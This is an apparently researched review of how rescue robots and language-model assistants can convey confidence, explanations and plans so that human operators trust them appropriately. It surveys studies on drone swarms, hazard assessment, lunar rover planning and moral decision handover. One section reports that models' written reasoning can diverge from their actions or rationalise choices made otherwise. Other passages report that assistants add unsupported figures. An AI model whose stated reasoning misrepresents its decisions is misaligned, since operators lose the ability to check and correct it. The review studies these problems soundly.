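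Confidence statements may also be more useful to people who have no time to check the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in experiments where people had a second task to do, graded alarms, such as "OK", "potentially too high" and "too high", led to better performance than two-level alarms. The students in their own study had only one task. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) cites another time-critical case, in which drivers took over from a self-driving system significantly faster before a collision when a simulated heartbeat conveyed how certain the system was.

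In the 2016 POMDP experiment, the people who searched buildings with a faulty robot also made much better use of its advice when it stated its confidence. They had little other evidence about whether a building was safe, whereas the students could work out the answer themselves. But Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit when people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots. The software gave its confidence as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1, and none of these formats helped. So if people can't use a confidence statement, changing its format is unlikely to help.

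### What it means for a probability to be calibrated

A robot's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90 per cent of the recommendations it makes with 90 per cent confidence should be right. Calibrated trust is a separate idea that concerns the operator. An operator who believes the stated probabilities of a badly calibrated robot will trust it too much or too little.

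Suppose two robots each make 50 recommendations with 90 per cent confidence and 50 with 60 per cent confidence. The leader is right 80 per cent of the time without help, so it makes sense for them to accept the 90 per cent recommendations and use their own judgement for the rest.

| | Calibrated robot | Overconfident robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right when it states 90% | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Right when it states 60% | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
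| Leader's correct decisions using this strategy | 45 + 40 = 85 | 35 + 40 = 75 |
| Leader's correct decisions without the robot | 80 | 80 |

The leader makes five more correct decisions with the calibrated robot than alone, but five fewer than alone with the overconfident robot, despite using its stated probabilities sensibly.

To be useful, the robot's confidence statements have to vary as well as be calibrated. A robot that is right 75 times in 100 and always states 75 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its statements can't help the leader tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. The further apart the calibrated probabilities are, the more they help the leader decide which recommendations to accept.

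A robot can also be calibrated on average but not in the building it is searching. If it is right 98 per cent of the time in dry warehouses and 82 per cent in cold stores, and visits both equally often, a stated confidence of 90 per cent will match its overall record but be too low in the warehouses and too high in the cold stores. The gas sensor that slowed down in the cold made the warehouse robot overconfident in the same way.

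Finding such errors takes more cases than a rescue team is likely to have. If a robot has been right in 45 of the 50 cases where it stated 90 per cent confidence, its true rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 per cent. Developers could collect more cases in drills, provided the drills include the cold, smoke and dust that the robot will meet in use. Until then, a warning such as "My gas sensor responds slowly below five degrees" may help the leader more than a precise percentage.

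### When the robot's reliability varies

A robot that was reliable in the last building may be unreliable in this one, and operators tend to decide how closely to check it based on its record. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether a fuller display keeps people from relying too much on that record. They gave 193 students and members of the community 120 missions in the vehicle task. The software was reliable on 90 per cent of missions for half of the participants and on 65 per cent for the others. Its reliability stayed the same throughout the session, so the experiment did not test how people react to a change.

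Participants had to judge the software's information as well as its recommendation. Accepting the right vehicle counted as correct only if they also recognised whether the information behind the recommendation was accurate. This made it harder to score well by agreeing with everything.

Participants using the less detailed of the two displays handled correct advice worse when the software was less reliable. The more detailed display removed that difference. It showed participants whether the software had made an error on the current mission, so they had less need to judge it by its past mistakes.

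Even with the fuller display, people rejected less of the wrong advice when the software was more reliable (65 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the less reliable software). Gegoff and colleagues think people with the more reliable software probably looked less closely at the explanation, though the experiment couldn't show whether they had failed to read it or had read it and missed the error.

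It is partly reasonable for an operator to check a reliable robot less. Suppose one robot is wrong 10 times in 100 and another 35 times. An operator who checks the first robot less closely might accept 3 or 4 of its 10 wrong recommendations and about 8 of the second robot's 35, so fewer errors would still get through from the more reliable robot. This becomes dangerous if the first robot's sensor fails and the operator keeps checking it as lightly as before.

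The source of an operator's trust may matter as well as the amount. Eloy and colleagues describe a study by Hussein and colleagues in which people worked with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more and reject its advice less often. They rejected more of its wrong advice and performed better when their trust came from transparency. Gegoff and colleagues describe a swarm experiment in which raising reliability from 70 to 90 per cent made people accept more advice without verifying it. Transparency improved the accuracy of their decisions by about the same amount at both levels.

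An operator may also trust a robot too little, ignoring good advice because the robot made a mistake earlier. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested ways to repair trust in a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. The robot apologised, promised to do better or gave further reasons to trust it. Each approach could work when the robot next asked the person to trust it, but not straight after the mistake. This suggests that a robot should explain an earlier error alongside its next recommendation, when the operator has to decide whether the error still matters.

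An apology can restore trust in a robot even when its fault remains. "Sorry about the last gas reading" gives the team leader no reason to believe the next one. An explanation such as "The last reading was wrong because the sensor was cold, and it has now warmed up" gives the leader a cause to ask about. If the sensor is still cold, the robot shouldn't try to win back the leader's trust.

### Warning the operator about misplaced trust

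Software could watch how an operator uses the robot's advice and step in when they seem to be relying on it too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a rule for this. Let *P*auto be the chance that the robot does a task correctly and *P*man the chance that the person would do it correctly alone. The person relies too much if they believe the robot is the better of the two when in fact

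*P*man > *P*auto

A person relies on the robot too much when they use it for a task they would do better themselves, and too little when they do a task themselves that the robot would do better. The software can't observe what the person believes, but it can infer this from whether they use the robot. It therefore needs only estimates of how well the robot would do the task (*P*auto) and how well the person would do it alone (*P*man).

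The researchers tested the rule with a drone simulator in an online experiment with 116 people. The drone flew over a road with 30 checkpoints, and at each one the participant could inspect a picture for potholes or let the drone do it. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather but only 50 per cent in bad weather. The researchers had designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75 per cent of the time. A gauge on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

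The software gave a warning if the person chose the automatic inspection when they would have done better alone, and had made the same mistake at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, the message "This choice might not be a good idea", or a drone with cartoon eyes, depending on the group.

People who received no warning kept relying on the drone in bad weather, even though the gauge showed its reliability had dropped. The warnings significantly changed people's choices. In one of the four groups, participants also told potholes from clear road significantly better than people without warnings. So people may not use information that is always on the screen until something draws their attention to it, which is a reason to be cautious about adding a permanent confidence figure to the leader's tablet.

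Each visual warning lasted only two seconds, so the warnings themselves took little time. However, the rule triggers a warning only after at least two poor choices, and a team leader may have only one choice to make. The simulator also had exact data on how much the weather had affected the drone. A robot with a faulty gas sensor may not detect that *P*auto has fallen, and then it would give no warning.

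*P*man is just as hard to estimate. Outside the warehouse, the leader may be able to do little better than guess which route is clear. If the leader would be right half of the time and the degraded robot 60 per cent of the time, following the robot is the better of the two choices, and the rule correctly gives no warning. Asking for another reading would be better still, but the rule doesn't include that option. A rescue version could give a warning whenever one more reading would be worth the delay.

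Researchers are also looking for signs of trust before the operator acts. Eloy and colleagues had 38 students wear caps that measure brain activity with near-infrared light while they worked in pairs with a software agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map. They found it feasible to use the 15 seconds of data before a decision to predict whether someone would trust the agent. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show whether the trust was misplaced, since that depends on whether the advice is right.

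### Deciding before seeing the advice

A robot could also withhold its recommendation until the operator has made a provisional choice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Its main drawback is that it slows people down. In the 2023 experiment with alien patients, hurried participants took longer when they decided first, though they relied less on wrong advice.

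People who choose first may still abandon their choice for a wrong answer, as some did in the 2025 face-matching experiment when they could no longer see the photographs. An operator who decides first therefore still needs a way to settle disagreements with the robot.

If the operator does have one, a first choice makes the advice more informative. Suppose there are two routes, of which one is right. The leader picks the right one 70 per cent of the time and the robot 80 per cent, and their errors have nothing to do with each other. In 100 cases, the outcomes would be:

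| | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader right** | 56 | 14 |
| **Leader wrong** | 24 | 6 |

The leader and the robot agree in 62 of 100 cases and are right in 56 of those, or 90 per cent. In the 38 cases where they disagree, the robot is right in 24, or 63 per cent. The leader can therefore act at once when they agree and check only when they disagree. If a one-minute check always shows which of them is right, the leader will be right in 94 of 100 cases, compared with 80 by always following the robot. Checking will take an average of about 23 seconds per case.

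The leader's agreement with the robot is evidence for a recommendation only if the leader chose independently. A leader who has already seen the recommendation may agree because of it, in which case the agreement adds no evidence. The robot and the leader can also agree and both be wrong if they share a source of error, such as a floor plan that wrongly shows the dock as open.

Experienced commanders often have a plan before the robot reports, so they might need only a few seconds to say, "We're going in by the corridor." The robot would then reply with its own choice and the most important difference between the two. But people can become attached to a plan once they have announced it, especially in front of a crew, and may reject good advice. And if the robot has found chlorine in the corridor, it should warn people at once instead of waiting for the commander to choose.

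### Explanations that are quick to check

Operators are more likely to check a recommendation if checking takes little effort. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, the fuller display put a symbol above a vehicle's bar for each condition the software had taken into account. If the map showed rain on the vehicle's path but there was no rain symbol above the bar, the software had missed the rain. Participants could see this without repeating the calculation.

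Participants made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average with this display, compared with 18 seconds with the less detailed one, and reported a lower workload. Gegoff and colleagues think that the symbols and bars saved time, whereas text in other experiments had slowed decisions. Participants also accepted correct advice 94 per cent of the time, up from 88 per cent.

Yet they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. The University of Western Australia group found the same pattern in 2025 when it combined six of its experiments on fuller displays. When people can check an explanation quickly, they can also glance at it and accept it, and a neat set of bars may look convincing even with a symbol missing. People did reject more wrong advice in the first IMPACT experiment, where they didn't have to search for the error.

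A rescue robot could help the operator check its advice by naming the one input that would change the recommendation if it were wrong, instead of displaying every input, and suggesting how to test it: "This depends on the air at the dock being clear. Check with your own meter at the dock door." The operator then has one thing to verify, and a second meter doesn't share the faults of the robot's sensor. But the robot can choose the right check only if its model includes the possible fault. If the model doesn't account for chlorine sinking, an operator who knows that it does may still need to ask for a reading near the floor.

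Operators can learn about the robot's more complicated weaknesses when no one is waiting for a decision. Eloy and colleagues cite advice to keep explanations simple while a team is in action and leave detailed ones for the review afterwards. In a review, the crew can compare the robot's gas readings with those from their own meters and see where it was wrong. They would also find mistakes that did no harm, such as when the robot wrongly reported a dock as clear but the crew wore suits to enter it.

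## Advice and reasons written by language models

A robot that explains itself with templates can only use the sentences its designer wrote. If the team leader at the warehouse asks, "What if we cut through the steel door?", the robot may have no reply. A language model can interpret the question and write an answer. It can also draw up the rescue plan. But its answers may be just as fluent when they are wrong.

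### Proposing a plan or explaining one

A language model can act as a planner, taking in the map, the gas readings and the leader's instructions and writing both the plan and the reasons for it. It can also act as an explainer when separate planning software, such as a POMDP or a route search, chooses the plan. It then puts the software's output into words and answers questions about it.

A language model's statements are easier to check when it only explains a plan that other software calculated. If the planning software calculates nine minutes for the dock route and the language model writes "six minutes", a simple program can compare the two numbers and withhold the sentence. If the language model proposed the route and estimated the time itself, there may be no separate calculation to compare with its estimate. Someone then has to test the plan in a simulator, check it against fixed rules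 or ask the operator to review it.

### A drone swarm that waits for confirmation

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, used a language model as the planner for a team of drones. The operator describes a goal, such as searching a collapsed building with a red roof, and the system works out what each drone should do:

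1. The operator speaks or marks an image. One program transcribes the speech, and another lists the objects in the drones' video.
2. The language model combines this into a structured record of the task, its target, its priority, any constraints and the area.
3. The model writes a plan, using stored facts about the drones, standard search tactics and worked examples. It assigns jobs to the drones, puts them in order and writes the code to carry them out.
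4. The operator sees a short summary of the plan, and can also open the model's written reasoning and inspect the code.
5. Nothing runs until the operator confirms. If the operator rejects the plan, perhaps because of a gust of wind missing from the model's data, the correction becomes a high-priority constraint and the model plans again.

This ensures only that the drones run the code the operator approved, although Ji and colleagues claim that it completely removes the risk of the language model introducing errors during execution. A hurried operator will probably read just the summary, which may not match the code. At the warehouse, the summary might be "Search the dock, then the pump room" while the code sends the robot down the corridor. A safer display would draw the route on the map directly from the code.

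If the system turned rejections into constraints, the team leader would not have to repeat that the dock is below ground. But if the leader rejected a route because of an outdated report, every later plan would avoid that route. The system should therefore record who set each constraint and when, so that the team can remove it.

Ten drone operators took part in the evaluation: three experts, four with intermediate experience and three novices. Each tried all four methods in each of ten simulated disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. Three drones had to map the area, find survivors by their heat and maintain a radio link. A mission failed if a drone crashed, lost the link or flew into a zone of strong wind.

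| | Operator writes the code | Basic language model | Framework without confirmation | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93% | 69% | 80% | 95% |
| Mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 71 | 69 | 43 | 28 |

The basic language model did badly without stored facts and worked examples. When it had them, human review raised the success rate from 62 to 94 per cent and added 76 seconds to the average mission.

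Half of the failures without review came from wind zones, which appeared at random places after the mission started. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the north-west. As in the first IMPACT experiment, this operator has a fact that the software lacks. The researchers did not report how often operators approved bad plans, rejected good ones or opened the written reasoning, so the results don't show whether the reasoning helped anyone judge a plan.

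The comparison with manual control is weak evidence for the framework. The full framework completed seven more missions in 100, a difference that could be chance. It was also faster, as expected, because the manual method required operators to write and debug Python code, which a rescue team would be unlikely to do in an emergency.

The workload figures are also unclear. The abstract gives a fall of 42.9 per cent, but the score fell by 42.9 points, or about 60 per cent. The text states that human feedback increased workload, but the results table shows a decrease. The table could be right if operators found failed missions frustrating, since the workload questionnaire includes frustration.

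### Fixing the order of tasks with logic

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, gave the language model a smaller part of the planning. Their system states the mission's rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and in what order. Many of the rules have this form:

□(event observed → ◇ response)

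The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". A rule written with these symbols might require that whenever a robot finds an injured person, a rescue eventually follows. Software converts the rules into an automaton, a diagram of the stages a mission can be in and the permitted moves between them. The planner accepts a sequence of tasks only if the sequence follows permitted moves to an acceptable end.

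The language model then breaks each task into steps. For a fire, it might propose finding, fetching and spraying water. It looks up similar plans in a library, accounts for the constraints and writes several possible sequences. Another program chooses among these and assigns the steps to robots. The operator can correct the robots' detections, revise the language model's steps and reassign tasks.

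The logic guarantees that the order of tasks in the plan obeys the rules. At the warehouse, a designer could add the rule

¬enter U suited

which means that the crew must not enter until they have put on suits. The planner would then reject any plan that sent them in unprotected, however convincing the language model's reasons were. The robot could also tell the leader exactly which rule had excluded the plan.

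But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a rescue an hour later would satisfy the rule about injured people. A gas leak that the sensors miss triggers no response, and the rule itself may be wrong. The logic also doesn't establish that water is suitable for a particular fire or that a robot can carry it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes robots can carry out their assigned actions and stay in continuous contact, which is unlikely in a disaster.

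In a simulated chemical plant with 40 robots, the system completed 96 per cent of tasks, compared with 76 per cent for the best alternative method. It obeyed all the ordering rules in an 11-minute mission with 41 tasks. However, the single operator made 140 inputs, mostly to identify or verify what the robots had detected. That is about one input every five seconds, a rate that a team leader who is also looking after a crew could not keep up.

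The researchers also tested the system with 18 volunteers, three of whom had relevant professional expertise. With the system, the quality of their plans, scored against experts' plans, rose from 7.9 to 9.0, and non-experts' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48. In a separate comparison, removing human verification cut the quality score from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks from about 98 to 57. People therefore still had to correct the content of the plans, even though the logic controlled the order.

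Finally, three operators and eight real robots completed all the tasks in a miniature industrial plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. A motion-capture system helped the robots locate themselves, but a burning factory would not have one.

### Judging several hazards together

A language model that recommends precautions has to interpret sensor readings as well as plan. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five models on 60 invented sets of indoor readings. In 20 of them, several readings were high but all were below their individual limits. In another 20, one reading exceeded its limit by 1 to 400 per cent. The other 20 tested whether the model could identify the hazard, for example by telling a carbon monoxide leak from a fire. Each model received every case three times as a table and three times as prose, giving 1,800 responses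 in total.

The combined cases are difficult because several tolerable exposures can add up to a dangerous one. Iqbal used a formula from US workplace safety rules, which divides each concentration *C* by its limit *L* and adds the results:

*E* = *C*₁/*L*₁ + *C*₂/*L*₂ + …

Precautions are needed when the readings, each divided by its limit, add up to more than 1. In one example, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine particles and organic vapours were each at about 80 per cent of their limits, giving a total of about 3.2. A model that checks each reading separately will not flag a problem, because each one is below its limit.

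The table shows the scores for recommended actions, where 1 means that the answers contained every action required, such as ventilating or evacuating.

| Model | Several raised readings | One reading over its limit | Identifying the hazard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
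| Kimi | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

All five models almost always detected when a single reading was over its limit, but three of them seldom recommended the right action. A developer who tests only whether a model detects danger could therefore overestimate the quality of its advice.

The scores have several weaknesses. The formula is meant for substances with similar effects on the body, so experts might disagree about some of the combined cases. The scoring counts required actions but does not deduct for unnecessary ones, so a model could score well by recommending every action. Iqbal concludes that all five models gave few or no precautionary warnings in the combined cases, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's score of 0.59.

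GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer models. The test cases are still useful because a developer can run them on whichever model a robot uses. The developer can also have ordinary software calculate the combined exposure, as Iqbal suggests, so that the warning doesn't depend on the language model.

### Explaining a planner's output

In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a language model assistant that explains route recommendations to scientists planning a rover's journey on the Moon. Separate planning software simulates many possible journeys and picks a route. The language model can look up the results and mission documents, and rerun the planner with a new start time, stop or order of sites. It cannot override the planner, and its instructions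 require every factual claim to come from a tool or the user's question.

A rescue robot could answer the question about the steel door in the same way. The language model would query the planner for the best route with the door open, including the time to cut it, and report the result.

Ho and colleagues tested four versions of the assistant on 115 questions. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, the share of factual claims supported by the planner's data or the documents was:

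| What the language model had | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| The question only | 27% |
| Instructions, but no tools or documents | 56% |
| Instructions and planning tools | 73% |
| Instructions, planning tools and documents | 91% |

Access to the planner made the answers much more reliable, but about one claim in 11 was still unsupported. If errors were independent, only 62 per cent of answers with five claims would be fully supported. Answers took about 11 seconds on average, nearly a fifth of the minute a team leader has.

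Some of the unsupported claims were precise. When asked how much time the rover had to spare, Claude Opus 4.8 added that one section of the route accounted for 1.4 hours of it, a number that no tool had supplied. A program that blocks any number that isn't in the planner's output would catch this, but it would miss a wrong account of how the planner works if that account contained no numbers. When asked in different words how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly described uncertainty as a tiebreaker.

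The language model answered such "how" and "why" questions less consistently than simple lookups and requests to rerun the planner. Its failures involved planner features that the documents didn't explain. Designers of a rescue robot could therefore give the model a written account of the planner's rules and rewards. They could also use templates for the recommendation and its main reason, and use the language model only for follow-up questions.

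Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 scored each other's answers, and the researchers checked these judgements against their own labels for 50 responses. Opus's judgements matched the labels 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4's matched only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The lower score that GPT-5.4 gave Opus, 65 per cent, is therefore poor evidence that Opus was less accurate. The researchers did not test whether scientists made better decisions with the assistant.

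### Whether written reasoning reflects the decision

When a language model chooses the plan, its written reasoning might have had little influence on the choice, even if it reads like a plausible record of how the model decided. This is harder to detect than an explanation that doesn't match a separate planner's decision, because there is no other record to check the reasoning against.

Researchers have studied this problem in vision-language-action models, which use camera images and instructions to control a robot's movements. Some of these models write out their reasoning before they act. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes how the physical outcome of the robot's actions can differ from the written plan. For example, a model might write "go around the debris" and then drive the robot into it.

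In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that faithfully reflects how it chose its action. They tested a self-driving model on 200 road scenes before and after further training to drive more accurately. A person judged whether the reasoning had changed and whether it matched the scene.

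Sideways steering improved most reliably when the reasoning improved too, but the driving often became more accurate even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the two are loosely connected, though the reasoning may still have influenced particular actions.

A more direct test is to change one input, as a developer could do with the yellow drum. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the image. Researchers can also edit the reasoning, for example by replacing "keep lane" with "turn right", and see whether the car turns.

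In the warehouse case, a developer could replace "chlorine in the corridor" in the model's reasoning with "corridor clear" and let the model finish. If it still recommended the dock and gave no other reason, the sentence about chlorine probably hadn't determined the recommendation. The developer would have to run this test before an emergency, because the leader has no time for it during one.

Foutter and colleagues also trained a model to keep its description of the scene, its justification and its action consistent. It responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to rare situations the researchers created by altering images. But they point out that consistent reasoning can still be a rationalisation of a decision the model reached in another way.

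An operator may not see the model's original reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of it. A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out a doubt or an error that would have warned the operator.

### Whether fluent text makes wrong advice more persuasive

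Palod and colleagues tested how written reasons affect people who can't easily check an answer. They gave high school graduates eight difficult problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with an AI answer that was right half of the time. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations and judged whether each answer was correct.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
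|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Seeing arguments for and against helped people most in rejecting wrong answers. According to the abstract, the full reasoning also increased acceptance regardless of correctness, but people who saw it accepted wrong answers no more often than those who saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and the researchers report no significance tests, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

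Some evidence suggests that polished writing can hide a useful warning. Participants found the full reasoning unhelpful for 44 per cent of answers. They accepted only 36 per cent of those answers and judged 67 per cent of them correctly. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged only 56 per cent correctly. Confusing reasoning may have been a sign that the model had struggled, and a fluent rewrite could remove that sign.

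In a larger experiment, written explanations made people more likely to follow advice, whether or not it was correct. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. People given explanations still made more accurate decisions, which can happen when most of the advice is right.

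Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had made the system equally accurate in both cases. Designers should therefore be careful about having a rescue robot say "The camera and the gas sensor agree." In the 2016 experiment with a faulty robot, a conflict between sensors did indicate an error, but two sensors can agree because neither can detect the hazard.

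Other evidence is more favourable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. Those who saw explanations from a language model answered 72.5 per cent correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the AI's answer. People with these explanations also recovered from wrong AI answers more often than any other group, but still less than half the time.

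This may be because everything needed to check an LSAT answer is on the page, so a reader can compare the explanation with the question and notice a faulty step. The team leader can't check "chlorine in the corridor" against the corridor itself, and would need to see the gas reading.

Offering evidence on request may not be enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that in studies of people using language models to find information, few inspected the sources behind an answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, but both sources and explanations made them less willing to ask follow-up questions. A leader who receives a fluent paragraph about the dock might therefore never ask about the air at floor level.

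### Tests with emergency personnel

The drone operators in Ji and colleagues' experiment are the closest to a rescue team's robot operators, but the researchers don't describe them as emergency workers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues had only three volunteers with relevant expertise. Neither team measured how often people caught a wrong plan.

For *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025), Ruan, Betta and colleagues asked emergency personnel in several countries what they wanted from robots. The responders valued information about what objects are, where they are relative to one another and what risks they pose. They also thought it could help predict unforeseen emergencies. A language model could put this information into words, but the survey measured attitudes and did not test whether responders would notice if a robot mistook a chlorine cylinder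 for a fire extinguisher.

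## Advice on choices about human lives

When the robot recommends the loading dock, the team leader mostly has to judge facts, such as whether there is chlorine in the corridor. Decisions about whom to rescue first, whether to send firefighters into danger and when to stop searching also depend on how much each outcome matters, which sensors can't measure.

Suppose the robot finds a second casualty, in the office, who is weaker than the one in the pump room. The crew can bring out only one person at a time. The table gives invented chances of survival for each order of rescue.

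| Order of rescue | Pump-room casualty | Office casualty | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump room first | 90% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Office first | 60% | 50% | 1.1 |

Given the same facts, a robot designed to save as many people as possible would recommend going to the pump room first, while one designed to help the person in most danger would recommend the office. If the robot gives only "Pump room first" and the survival figures for that order, the leader won't learn that another reasonable rule would reverse the advice. A better message would be "Pump room first saves slightly more people on average, but office first gives the weaker casualty a better chance."

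Sending in firefighters raises the same problem. If going in raised a casualty's chance of survival by 20 percentage points but carried a 1 per cent chance of killing a firefighter, it would save more lives on average than staying out. An officer could still refuse out of duty to the crew. A robot can estimate the chance that anyone is still alive in a building, but whether that chance justifies continuing the search depends on the risk to the crew and where else they could search.

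A fire service can agree on such weights before an emergency, just as designers set the rewards in a robot's decision model. The leader would still need to know which rule the robot is applying in order to notice when that rule doesn't suit the case.

### A robot that hands over sensitive decisions

A robot could also leave the hardest decisions to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this at Delft University of Technology in a simulation based on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with its robot. The simulated robot searches a burning building with 14 offices while a participant supervises. Four decisions come up:

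- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to put out a fire or evacuate a mildly injured victim first
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim

Each time, the robot predicts how morally sensitive the situation is on a scale from 0 to 6. If the score is above a threshold, it asks the participant to decide. Otherwise, it decides itself. It explains why it or the participant should decide, rather than what to do, and the participant can overrule the robot's choice of who decides.

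To build the formulas for the score, the researchers asked firefighters which features of a situation mattered most. They then had 54 people rate the moral sensitivity of situations with different combinations of these features. For sending in a firefighter to rescue someone, the formula is

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T* − 0.48*D*

where *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, the score is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47.

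The people who rated the situations also said how comfortable they would be with a robot making the decision. On average, they became uncomfortable at a score of about 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues built one robot with a threshold of 3.5 and another with a threshold of 5.0. In a situation scored 4.47, the first robot would ask the participant to decide, and the second would decide itself.

The score reflects how people feel about a situation, which may not match the number of lives at stake or the chance that the robot is wrong. In the formula for finding the source of the fire, one victim adds half a point more than several victims do. A sensor fault could also hide a dangerous decision from the supervisor. If a faulty thermometer gave a reading below the safety threshold, the score of 4.47 would fall to 2.56, and both robots would make the decision themselves.

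### Showing people the consequences

In the experiment, 72 people from the university and the researchers' personal contacts worked with both robots. Everyone saw the options, the sensitivity score and who would decide. A third saw only this. Another third also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the score, and the rest also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

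| | Robot with threshold 3.5 | Robot with threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the participant | 71% | 19% |
| Trust in the robot's morality (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in its ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Meaningful human control (0 to 100%) | 51% | 47% |

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should understand and be able to influence what a system does, so that they can fairly be held responsible for it. The researchers scored it by the weakest of five measures, including how well participants understood the robot. The difference in the first row of the table was built into the design. All the other differences were statistically significant except the one in trust in ability.

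Participants overruled the more autonomous robot more often, but they still left it most of the decisions that the researchers thought a person should make. When the score was 4.2 or higher and this robot kept the decision, participants took over only 27 per cent of the time. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the two robots differed in autonomy. A supervisor's power to intervene is therefore weak protection if the robot doesn't ask for a decision.

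People who saw the consequences took over more decisions than people in the other two groups. When the robot was more autonomous, they took over more often as the score rose above 4.1, a trend the other groups didn't show. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on more moral responsibility when they see what could happen. That is plausible, but people may also have taken over because the consequences gave them enough information to choose, whereas the bar chart showed why a decision was sensitive but gave little help in making it.

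The explanations did not significantly affect trust or the score for human control. They also made no difference to the share of victims rescued, though most participants rescued everyone, so there was little room for improvement. The experiment shows that consequences changed who decided, but not that they improved the decisions.

The researchers wrote the lists of consequences by hand before the experiment. A rescue robot would have to produce its own lists, perhaps from its planning software, and could leave out a consequence. For example, "Go in now because the casualty may survive" would be dangerously incomplete if the roof was about to fall.

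### Contrasts, general rules and adapted explanations

Three Delft bachelor theses from 2024 tested other explanations in the same simulation. Each compared 20 people who saw a new explanation with 20 who saw the bar chart. The bar-chart groups' scores are almost identical across the theses, which suggests that the students shared one comparison group. If so, a quirk in that group could affect all three results.

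Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, added contrastive explanations of why the robot had or hadn't made a decision itself. Software searched for the smallest change in the situation that would have reversed that choice. In the example above, the robot with the lower threshold could explain, "If the building had 60 minutes left, I would decide this myself." The contrastive explanations raised trust in the robot's ability from 5.38 to 5.82 out of 7. Participants intervened less often and were less satisfied with the explanations, but neither difference was significant. The thesis doesn't report how good the decisions were.

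*Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024) found that people who read the feature contributions as text trusted the robot more on average than people who saw them in a bar chart. But 14 of the 20 people in the text group had a university degree, compared with 3 in the chart group, and the text group was also more inclined to trust technology in general, so the text may not have caused any of the difference in trust.

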